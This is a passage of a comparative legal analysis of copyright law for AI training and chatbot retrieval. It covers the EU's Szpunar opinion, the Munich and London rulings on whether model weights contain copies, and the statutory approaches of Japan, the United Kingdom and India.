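The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a more definite rule. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals, not to get around paywalls, and to keep their crawlers off sites that authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright. They also promise to take steps against infringing output and to accept complaints from copyright owners. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but signing it helps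 a company show that it complies with Article 53. Robots.txt, which Judge Stein compared to a sign on a lawn, can therefore have legal force in Europe, at least for training.

Publishers cannot easily check whether companies respect their opt-outs. Article 53 also requires each company to publish a summary of its training material, but the Commission's template requires large companies to list only the top 10% of scraped domains by volume of content, so a regional news site may well not appear. The Commission can fine companies that break the rules, but publishers have no claim of their own under Article 53 and would still have to sue for infringement.

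### Why Szpunar called the training questions hypothetical

The Hungarian court paused Like Company's lawsuit and sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court of Justice's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) sets them out. The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and the Hungarian judges will then apply its ruling to the facts. Other national courts will also have to follow the ruling in similar cases.

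In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions because, in his view, there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use Article 15 covers. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles, so it had no other right to rely on. A newspaper that owns the copyright in its articles would not be limited to Article 15.

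Like Company chose a poor case for testing the law on training, and no one else can fix that now. If the judges follow Szpunar, the EU will have waited more than a year and a half for a ruling that doesn't address training, the question with the most money at stake. The next chance may come from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could refer its own questions if the LAION dispute reaches it.

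### Why he thinks training is generally lawful

Szpunar discussed training at length anyway. In the introduction to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he describes some of these views as provisional and reserves the right to refine them in later cases.

Szpunar first considered whether training involves copying at all. Bonadio and colleagues had argued that training as such is not reproduction, while *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argued that it may be. Szpunar concluded that using works for training does involve reproducing them. He dealt separately with whether the finished model contains copies, a question that courts in Munich and London have also faced.

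Szpunar next considered whether Article 4 excuses those copies. He concluded from its wording, context and purpose that, as a rule, it does. He then checked this conclusion against the "three-step test", which international treaties and EU law apply to every copyright exception. An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

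Schrepel (2026) reports in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce income from it. But like Judge Alsup in the Anthropic case, Szpunar thought that copyright does not protect owners against competition as such. He also thought that negotiating licences one by one would be very costly. He concluded that the three-step test did not require a narrower reading of Article 4.

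The exception still has two limits, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). A company may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. It must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar named robots.txt as a common way to opt out, along with Google-Extended, which a site can list in robots.txt to refuse certain AI uses by Google. He thought a reservation in a site's terms could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it, which is close to what the Hamburg judges said.

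For an owner who opts out in time, the result is very different from the one under American law. The thirteen authors who sued Meta lost because they had no evidence of harm to their sales. A European author with a valid opt-out doesn't need that evidence, because the exception no longer applies. An author who never opted out probably couldn't win under Article 4, even with excellent evidence of lost sales.

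Google also argued in the Hungarian court that Hungarian law did not apply because it had not trained the chatbot in Hungary. Copyright is territorial, and most large models come from companies that can train them elsewhere. Under the preamble to the AI Act, every company that sells a model in the EU should respect opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. But the preamble is not binding, and a publisher suing for infringement would probably still have to show that some of the copying took place in the EU.

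### When retrieval infringes

Szpunar considered the questions about Gemini's answers the important ones. A chatbot that fetches an article from a publisher's site and uses it to answer someone makes an online use of that article, so Article 15 applies. The publisher's right covers the form in which the article expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. It is meant to protect the investment in producing the publication without giving publishers a monopoly over the news.

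Under his test, retrieval can infringe the right to control copying in either of two ways:

1. The chatbot got the article unlawfully, in particular by bypassing an effective technical measure that restricts access or scraping, such as a paywall.
2. The answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the user no longer needs to open the original.

If neither applies, the temporary copies the software makes along the way don't need the publisher's permission. The publisher also has the right to control whether the article is made available to the public, and a chatbot generally infringes that right when its answers systematically reuse the article's expression to that extent.

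The first way resembles the American law against breaking digital locks, and robots.txt probably doesn't count as an "effective" measure in the EU either. So a site's robots.txt file could validly opt it out of training without making retrieval unlawful.

Google argued that it was not liable because its answers reach no "new public", since anyone on the internet can already read the articles, and because they are short enough to count as "very short extracts". Like Company replied that only a title can be used without permission. Bonadio and colleagues are closer to Google's position and think short paraphrased summaries fall outside Article 15. Szpunar did not accept that paraphrasing alone exempts an answer from the law.

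He also rejected Google's argument that a publisher who makes its articles freely available has implicitly agreed to their use by chatbots. Blocking Google's bots may harm a site's place in search results, so not blocking them is weak evidence of what a publisher wants.

### Two answers about a ticket seller

Suppose a local news site publishes this item, which is invented, and that this is the whole article:

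> Ilona Varga has opened the ticket office on Badacsony pier early in the morning for thirty-one years. On Friday she will lock it for the last time. A machine is replacing her, and she points out that it doesn't tell tourists to bring an umbrella.

A user asks a chatbot what is happening at the pier. It fetches the page and could answer like this:

> Ilona Varga, who has sold ferry tickets at Badacsony for 31 years, is leaving on Friday. A ticket machine will replace her.

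Or like this:

> Ilona Varga has opened the Badacsony ticket office early each morning for 31 years. She notes that the machine replacing her has never told a tourist to take an umbrella. She will lock the office for the last time on Friday.

Szpunar's test allows the bare answer because it takes only facts, even though most users would then have no reason to open the article. The paraphrase probably infringes. It changes many of the words but keeps the gulls, the umbrella and the order in which the writer introduces them, and its readers don't need the original. The result would be less certain if the item were the opening of a 900-word article about the ferry, because the user might still want the rest.

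If the site had put the item behind a paywall and the chatbot had used deception to get past it, retrieving the item could infringe even if the chatbot gave only the bare answer.

Either chatbot answer may keep a reader from visiting the site. The reporter's main expense was probably going to the pier and talking to Varga, but the test protects only her sentence about the gulls, not the facts she learned there. This follows from the rule that nobody owns facts, and a right over the news itself would be worse. But it lets a company avoid liability by making its chatbot's answers plainer, without sending publishers any more readers.

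The answer about the dolphins seems to pass the test easily. It described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and reported that critics were worried about the animals and the environment. None of this was in the article. Google told the Hungarian court that most of the answer was a "hallucination", and Rijo reports that Szpunar did not think the example appeared to infringe. An answer that contains little of the article can't reuse much of its expression, so inventing facts helps a chatbot's provider under Article 15. A publisher whose name appears on invented facts may have a separate claim for harm to its reputation.

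### Who is responsible for an answer

A chatbot responds only when a user prompts it, so its provider could argue that the user did the copying. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument about Perplexity's shopping assistant. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if the infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

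The test avoids making a provider liable for every odd answer a user manages to extract, but it leaves "appropriate measures" vague. Cornelißen suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages, and automatically comparing each answer with the article. According to Schrepel, Szpunar thought Google seemed to have suitable measures in place. The Hungarian court would have to decide whether that is right, and a publisher outside the company will find it hard to prove that Google lacked them.

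### Whether publishers can say no

Szpunar believes his approach leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel, who writes on competition law, thinks the opinion's balance depends on this assumption. He counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion and found that 18 have no cited source, although he accepts that several of them are standard.

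His main evidence against this assumption is a point about search that Szpunar himself made when rejecting implied consent. A publisher that refuses Google risks losing its search traffic, while Google can take the same news from another publisher.

This is convincing about Google and about news that many outlets report. It is less convincing about OpenAI, which has separate crawlers for search and training, or about a story that only one site has. Google-Extended also weakens it somewhat, because Google has said that a site can use this signal to stay out of Gemini without affecting its place in search. But Google designed the signal for Gemini, not for the AI summaries in its search results, which may matter more to publishers because they appear where people used to click on links. Schrepel points out that the European Commission had been investigating the same conduct under competition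 law for eleven months when Szpunar gave his opinion, which doesn't mention the investigation. If the problem is that Google ties search to AI, competition law is a more direct remedy than a finer test for paraphrases.

Publishers also complain that opt-outs put the burden on the wrong party. A company can take material by default, while the owner has to know about each crawler, choose a valid opt-out signal, and publish it before the crawler arrives. An opt-out on a newspaper's own site may not affect copies of its articles elsewhere. Seiden and colleagues' experiment showed that opting out late also achieves little.

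Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced on 30 October 2026 that they would treat one shared signal in robots.txt as a refusal of AI training (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). An Anthropic employee drafted the proposal. None of the three companies honours the signal yet. No existing robots.txt rule counts as the signal, so even a publisher that already tells all robots to stay out will have to add it.

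The signal is mainly for training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will also keep a site's pages out of Gemini's retrieval. The companies' agreement doesn't determine what legally counts as an opt-out, so a publisher could still argue that an older signal was valid under Article 4.

The European Copyright Society, an association of copyright scholars, has the opposite worry. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned the Court that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which multinationals from outside Europe sell AI as a service. The society doubts that this would settle how creators give consent or share in the revenue. Large companies can afford licences more easily than European start-ups can. But the warning applies less to Szpunar's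 approach than to a judgment that went further, because his approach leaves most training and all bare facts free and would therefore require far fewer licences than the society feared.

National governments could strengthen publishers' bargaining position without changing the test. In an earlier case about an Italian law, Szpunar had said that Article 15 aims to give publishers a fair share of online services' revenue, according to SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation*. On 19 November 2026 he gave an opinion on a Belgian law that makes online services negotiate with publishers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that a country may supervise such negotiations and make the services disclose the information needed to work out a payment. He adds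 that publishers must stay free to refuse or to charge nothing, and that neither side can be forced into a contract. On that view, Hungary could require Google to negotiate with Like Company and disclose the relevant figures, but could not require it to reach an agreement.

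## One question in Munich and London: does a trained model contain copies?

If a trained model contains copies of songs or photographs, anyone who stores or distributes it may infringe copyright, even if the developer collected its training data lawfully. Two courts disagreed about this in November 2025. On 4 November, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. On 11 November, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine German song lyrics.

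### What a model keeps

A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and the file is far too small to hold everything the model was trained on. In the London case, an expert compared a data set used to train Stable Diffusion, at about 220 terabytes, with the finished weights, which were about 64,000 times smaller at 3.44 gigabytes. The data set contained nearly six billion pictures, so the weights have room for less than one byte per picture, and a single letter of text normally takes one byte.

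But the model doesn't divide the space equally. If a text appears only once in the training data, other texts soon swamp its effect on the weights. If it appears hundreds of times, the small adjustments add up until the model gives a high probability to each of its words in turn. The model can then produce the text in order, which researchers call memorisation, even though nobody could find the text by reading the file. The experts in London agreed that a model can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise particular works.

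*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which means getting the model to output what it has memorised. Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction. They require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because a model can produce shorter matches by chance. A model that gives each correct token a 50% chance would produce 50 in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts, while one that gives each a 99% chance would do so about six times in ten.

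The amount of text that researchers can recover from a model varies widely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 books and found that memorisation depended on both the model and the book. They extracted the whole of the first *Harry Potter* book, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered between 4% and 96% of the same book from four commercial models, but 10% or less in most of their experiments with other books.

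These results don't contradict the tests in *Kadrey*, which recovered very little of the plaintiffs' books from Llama, because a model can memorise far more of J. K. Rowling's work than of Richard Kadrey's.

Some published figures are much less reliable. The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that, after further training on novels, models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that its method counted matches of only five words, such as "two cups on the table". The method also involved giving the model detailed plot summaries and pooling 100 answers to each, which produced about 100 times as much text as the book. He published his criticism because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked him about citing the paper. A court that accepted the figure might find a copy of a book in a model that had memorised little of it.

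### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the collecting society that sued Grundig over tape recorders, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. They included "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions. OpenAI replied that its models learn patterns and statistical correlations and that their output depends on what the user types, as SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) reports.

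The court first had to decide whether the models contained the lyrics. It compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts and thought this enough to prove memorisation, according to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by chance.

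The Munich court then had to decide whether memorised lyrics are copies in law. EU law gives authors control over direct or indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form". The judges held that the weights fix the lyrics in a physical form, and that people can perceive them indirectly by using the chatbot. PwC's *LG München* adds that the judges considered it irrelevant that the weights hold only probabilities. Their decision is the opposite of the American piano-roll ruling of 1908, which required a copy that people could read.

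A file of model weights is in one respect much closer to a record than to a singer, because a company can duplicate it on a thousand servers and each duplicate will produce the same song. This difference matters because one might object that GEMA had proved only that the models can produce the lyrics. A singer who knows "Atemlos" by heart can do that too, and nobody thinks her memory infringes copyright.

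OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made to prepare the training data, but not memorisation in the model (Förster, 2026). Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains that the exception permits analysis, and that a model that permanently keeps the lyrics goes beyond analysing them.

This distinction is hard for a developer to apply. The same training run produces the patterns and the memorised songs, and the developer may find out which songs the model has memorised only by testing it afterwards. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces the risk of memorisation but can't eliminate it. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reads it as excluding the training process itself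 from the exception. Förster reads it as excluding only what the model memorises, in which case it doesn't help the owner of a web page that the model has not memorised.

The judges held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the answers, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models. The result might differ if a user had to trick the chatbot into reciting a song. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages, and disclose its use of the lyrics and the revenue it earned. It rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

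### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers, accused the British company Stability AI of scraping millions of them to train Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's High Court judgment, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), explains why little of the case was left by the end of the trial. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom, and its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures.

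Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or dealing in pirated goods. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company infringes copyright if it imports or distributes an article that it has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". Section 27 defines that term to include any imported article whose "making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". The rule stops a pirate from printing books abroad and shipping them to Britain. Getty argued that it also covered Stable Diffusion, because making the weights had involved storing Getty's photographs without permission. Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of the photographs.

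Stability answered that an "article" has to be a physical object. Smith disagreed. English courts treat most statutes as "always speaking", applying them to technology Parliament could not have foreseen. In 1988 people kept electronic copies on floppy disks, and Smith saw no reason to exclude copies in the cloud.

She nevertheless ruled against Getty, because an infringing copy must itself be a copy of the work. In a 2004 case, a memory chip had held Sony's copyright work for a fraction of a second, and the judge treated the chip as an infringing copy only for that time. Smith held that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained any of Getty's works, even briefly. She thought it irrelevant that Stability had copied the photographs to train the model.

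The wording of section 27 gives Getty a reasonable argument, since it refers to how someone made the article and doesn't mention what the article contains. But that reading is so broad that it would cover a new recipe book by a cook who had photocopied a hundred others without permission and learned from them. The photocopying infringes copyright, but it would be strange to call the new book a pirated copy of the other hundred. Getty also argued from the purpose of the act, saying that the rule should stop companies from infringing abroad and importing the results. Smith's reply to this was weaker. She answered that Parliament can't have meant to cover a model that isn't an infringing copy, which assumes the point in dispute.

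### How much of the difference is law

| | Munich: lyrics | London: photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of memorisation | Large parts of the lyrics, from simple prompts | None, and Getty did not allege any |
| Statutory wording | Reproduction "by any means and in any form" | An imported article must be an "infringing copy" |
| Place of training | Not decisive, since the claim concerned the finished models and their answers | Outside the UK, so Getty dropped the training claim |
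| Does the model contain copies? | Yes, of the nine lyrics | No |

Most of the difference comes from the evidence. The 1988 Act defines copying as reproducing a work "in any material form", including storing it "in any medium by electronic means", which is about as broad as the EU wording. If GEMA had sued in London with the same printouts, OpenAI could not have relied on Smith's finding that Stable Diffusion stores no works. It would have had to argue that a model doesn't store a song that it can reproduce. Getty would probably have lost this point in Munich too, because German civil courts generally work from the facts the parties present, and Getty presented no memorised photograph.

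The two rulings could therefore both be right, since a model can contain copies of "Atemlos" and none of a particular photograph of a football match. Smith's reasoning might even help some authors. She found that downloading Stable Diffusion would have counted as importing it if the model had been an infringing copy, and that people in the UK may have downloaded it millions of times. A publisher could try the same argument against a model from which researchers have extracted an entire book, but the publisher would also have to show that the developer knew or had reason to believe the model was an infringing copy.

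Legal tradition explains much less of the difference between the rulings. Smith, the common-law judge, spent most of her analysis on the words of a statute and quoted an earlier judge's warning that courts "cannot fill gaps" in statutes. The Munich judges, working from a code, extended broad wording to a new technology. Smith did much the same with the word "article" but refused to do so with "copy". Tradition may have mattered more to the exception, which the Munich judges interpreted in light of its purpose, as the Federal Court of Justice had done with the private copying exception in 1955.

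Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, and no judgment had appeared by early December. The Munich court saw no need to consult the EU's highest court. Szpunar discusses "the trained model in itself" among possible acts of reproduction in the part of his opinion that he calls hypothetical.

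### Training in another country

Getty's failed training claim exposes a gap in national copyright law. A company can train a model in a country with favourable rules and then offer it everywhere else. If the model contains no copies, British law, as Smith reads it, does not stop anyone from importing it. If it contains copies, the company can keep it on foreign servers and let British users reach it through a website, which Getty accepted is not importing it.

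The Munich order has a similar limit, because its ban on storing the lyrics covers only infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could run the models elsewhere, though it would still have to stop ChatGPT from giving the lyrics to German users. It could do that by filtering the answers, which would leave the lyrics in the weights.

An owner can instead sue where the training happened. Getty is doing so in the Northern District of California, according to Mills & Reeve. Judges Alsup and Chhabria ruled in the Anthropic and Meta cases in that district, so Stability can argue that its training was fair use.

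In July 2026 the Munich court took a different approach in GEMA's suit against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. The suit concerned six songs, again including "Atemlos". The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno to copy them in the United States to train a model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Suno had admitted using one of the songs, "Forever Young", during development, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that the court also held Suno liable for damages. The court has not set an amount, and this ruling isn't final either.

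European courts normally judge copying by the law of the country where it happened. A German court deciding whether to ban copying in America would therefore ordinarily have to apply American law, including fair use, on which American judges disagree. English courts can also hear some claims about copying abroad. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court allowed one under American copyright law against an English maker of *Star Wars* helmets. Getty might have been able to bring such a claim against Stability in London, but it would have faced the same fair use defence there as in California.

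## Japan, the United Kingdom and India: three attempts to settle the matter by statute

Companies can choose where to train their models, so a country's copyright rules affect how attractive it is to the AI industry. Since 2019, Japanese law has let companies copy most works for training without permission or payment. British governments have twice proposed allowing commercial training without a licence, but dropped the plan both times. In India, an official committee wants AI companies to pay for a licence that copyright owners could not refuse, but a judge in Delhi ruled on training before Parliament had changed the law.

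### Japan's enjoyment test

Japan adopted an exception for computer analysis in 2009, one of the first in the world. Technology companies wanted something broader, ideally a defence like American fair use, but copyright owners opposed this. In May 2018 Japan passed a compromise, a group of flexible exceptions. The most important of these for AI is Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act.

Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. "Enjoyment" means roughly what a reader gets from a novel or a listener from a song. The article gives three examples of permitted uses: testing recording technology, analysing data, and processing a work in a way that no human perceives. A manufacturer may therefore film a painting to test a camera, and a company may train an AI model on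 a million novels. The article covers commercial uses too, and owners can't opt out.

The permission does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and the way it is used. The clearest example is a company that copies a database for computer analysis without paying, when the owner sells the database for that purpose.

These two tests were not written with chatbots in mind. In March 2024 a committee of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body responsible for copyright, published guidance on how they apply to AI. It had received about 25,000 public comments on a draft of the guidance, which does not bind judges.

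The committee pointed out that a developer can have two purposes. For example, it might train an image generator on one manga artist's drawings so that users can produce pictures of her characters. The training is data analysis, but the developer also wants people to enjoy her drawings, so Article 30-4 does not apply. It would apply if the developer wanted only her style, which copyright does not protect. The committee reasoned similarly about retrieval. If a company copies articles into an index so that its chatbot can show users their wording, enjoyment is one of the purposes.

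The committee thought that an owner can't prevent training just by objecting to it. But if a newspaper blocks AI crawlers in robots.txt and sells its archive for data analysis, or evidently plans to, getting around the block to copy that archive could count as unreasonable harm. Robots.txt can therefore matter legally in Japan, but mainly for an owner with data to sell, whereas any owner can use the EU's opt-out. The committee also thought that losing sales to AI works in a similar style does not generally count as harm, which is close to Judge Alsup's view in the Anthropic case.

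### Three newspapers against Perplexity

The Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest newspaper, sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025. The newspaper claims that Perplexity accessed 119,467 of its articles between February and June that year (Currier, *Japan’s largest newspaper, Yomiuri Shimbun, sues AI startup Perplexity for copyright violations*, 2025). It wants Perplexity to stop using its articles and to pay about ¥2.17 billion (The Star, *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles*, 2025). That is roughly ¥18,000, or a little over $120, per article.

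Two other newspapers, the Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei, sued Perplexity together on 26 August and want ¥2.2 billion each. They allege that Perplexity has copied and stored their articles since at least June 2024, according to MLex's *Japan's Nikkei, Asahi newspapers sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025). They also accuse the company of ignoring robots.txt and attributing inaccurate summaries to them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that some of the articles in the two lawsuits were behind paywalls.

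The newspapers object mainly to Perplexity storing their articles and retrieving them to answer questions. The 2024 guidance gives AI companies the least help on this point. Article 47-5, another exception from 2018, lets search services show small parts of works alongside their results. It would probably cover a snippet but not an answer that repeats most of an article.

OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026) reports that Perplexity disputes the claims. Briefly's *Asahi, Nikkei sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* includes the company's usual defence of ignoring robots.txt, which is that a user had asked the question. That argument could hurt Perplexity's case under Article 30-4, which does not cover copying meant to let someone else enjoy a work. The argument would be more helpful to Perplexity if the court decided that the user, not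 the company, had made the copy.

Article 30-4 may well have prevented lawsuits over training. Many of the American lawsuits against AI companies are about training, while the best-known Japanese ones are about the answers AI products give. But the statute is only one possible reason for this difference. Japan has no American-style statutory damages, so suing is less rewarding, and companies train most of the largest models elsewhere.

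Some Japanese copyright owners also dispute that developers may train on their work without permission. In October 2025 an association that represents anime and game companies told OpenAI that training its video generator, Sora 2, may have infringed copyright, because the videos closely resembled its members' works. The complaint is similar to the committee's point about mixed purposes. A developer will find it harder to argue that it only wanted to analyse data if it knows its model produces famous characters on request and does nothing to change that.

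### Four years of British proposals

Since 2014, British law has allowed people to copy works for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office, the government agency responsible for copyright, announced that it would extend this exception to any purpose. The plan was more generous to AI companies than EU law because copyright owners couldn't have opted out, though they could still have charged for access to their works.

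Musicians and publishers protested, and a House of Lords committee told the government to reconsider. In February 2023 a minister told Parliament that the plan would not go ahead. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and many more people now understood what was at stake. The government then asked AI companies and copyright owners to agree on a voluntary code of practice, but the talks failed a year later.

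A new government tried again in December 2024, with a consultation on four options:

1. leave the law as it was;
2. require a licence for training in all cases;
3. allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out;
4. allow it unless the owner opts out, and make AI companies more transparent about their training data.

The government preferred the fourth option, which resembles EU law. Its consultation received more than 11,500 responses. Of the people who used the online form, 88% wanted licences to be required in all cases and only 3% chose the government's preferred option. Respondents were not representative of the public, since people who make a living from copyright had the strongest reason to reply. Still, the result showed ministers that their compromise had almost no support among the people it was meant to reassure.

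Meanwhile Parliament was debating a bill about access to data, which originally had little to do with copyright. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, proposed an amendment that would have made AI companies disclose which works they had used and which crawlers had collected them. She argued that owners can't enforce their rights against copying they can't see. In the first half of 2025 the Lords repeatedly voted for versions of her proposal, and the elected House of Commons repeatedly removed them. Once, the Commons relied on its privilege over public spending, because a disclosure duty would have needed a publicly funded regulator.

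The Lords gave way in June, and the bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act requires the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months, but does not require AI companies to do anything about copyright.

The report was due in March 2026. On 18 March the technology secretary told Parliament that the government no longer preferred the opt-out, but she did not choose another option. Seven months later Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister that the government "has yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take". In her letter, House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked about several promises, including a consultation on AI replicas of people, originally planned for the summer, and a review of how creators can control their works online. She also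 asked which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright, which a government reorganisation had left unclear.

The government has also put off action on transparency. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice as part of its review of creators' control.

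The old law therefore still applies, and a company that copies works in Britain to train a commercial model probably needs a licence. This is close to the option 88% of the online respondents wanted, but the law has little effect if companies train abroad. The Court of Appeal can't rule on training because Getty dropped its training claim. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says the appeal will leave some issues open.

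### A licence that Indian owners could not refuse

In December 2025 a committee led by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) published a working paper called *One Nation One License One Payment*. It proposed a compulsory licence for AI training, which would work roughly like this:

1. An AI company could train on any copyrighted work that it had accessed lawfully. The owner couldn't refuse.
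2. Once the company earned money from the model, it would pay a percentage of its worldwide revenue from it. A committee appointed by the government would set the rate, which companies and owners could challenge in court.
3. The company would pay a single non-profit body made up of organisations that represent copyright owners.
4. Those organisations would pay owners who had registered their works for this purpose, including owners who weren't members.

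The committee also wanted companies to pay for models they had already trained.

Unlike the American piano-roll licence of 1909, a percentage of revenue sets the total payment without counting uses, but the Indian organisations would still have to divide the money. At a rate of 1%, a company that earned $10 billion from its models would pay $100 million. If owners had registered 50 million works and shared the money equally, each work would earn $2 before administrative costs. Equal shares would pay the same for a novel as for a short blog post, but any other formula would rely on rough guesses about value.

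The plan would help small copyright owners and new AI companies. A blogger could be paid without hiring a lawyer, and a start-up would get the same terms as Google and pay nothing until it had revenue. The plan's weakest feature is its claim on worldwide revenue. If 20 countries each took 1%, a company would owe 20% of its revenue. India could avoid this problem by taking a share only of revenue earned in India, but that would bring in much less money, since many Indians use chatbots for free.

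Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, had a seat on the committee and formally dissented. It compared compulsory royalties to a tax on innovation and wanted an exception for training, with an opt-out for copyright owners. Under the committee's plan, a newspaper could not stop a competitor from training a chatbot on its archive, or charge more than the official rate for that use. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) noted in August that the working paper had no legal force and that no amendment had been enacted.

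### ANI v OpenAI

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, over both model training and ChatGPT's answers. It asked for a temporary order against OpenAI while the case continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused the order on 24 July 2026, after 32 hearings according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. His findings are provisional and do not bind the judge who will decide the case.

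India's copyright statute has a "fair dealing" defence, which is narrower on paper than fair use. The use must be fair and must be for one of the purposes in the statute. OpenAI relied on a clause about "private or personal use, including research". Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains how Bansal applied it. He found that OpenAI had reproduced ANI's works by storing them, even temporarily. But he thought a company's use can be private, and that this one was, because only OpenAI's models had access to the stored works. He also thought research need not be done by humans. OpenAI's commercial purpose did not rule out the defence, since the statute excludes commercial uses only in certain other clauses.

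Bansal then found the use fair because OpenAI had used the works only for training, ANI had shown no loss of subscribers or market share, and generative AI has large public benefits.

His reading of "private" is hard to accept. Almost any company can keep its copies on its own servers, so nearly all internal copying would pass that part of the test, leaving only the fairness test to exclude any of it. This turns a narrow defence into something much closer to fair use. ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

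ANI's evidence was also weak. Like the Hungarian publisher of the dolphin story, it relied on articles it had published after the models' training cut-off dates. ChatGPT had probably found them through retrieval, and Bansal thought its answers were not similar enough to the articles to infringe. Even when ANI used prompts designed to extract its text, it did not get substantial copies. ANI had not argued that retrieval infringes in general, so Bansal did not decide whether it does.

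Some of ANI's conduct counted against it. It could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers but hadn't, although OpenAI had since blocked ANI's site itself. ANI had also offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024. Bansal took the offer as a sign that money could compensate ANI if it won, so ANI didn't need a temporary order. In New York, evidence of a licence price helps publishers because lost fees can weigh against fair use, but an Indian publisher that wants a temporary order may now hesitate to state a price.

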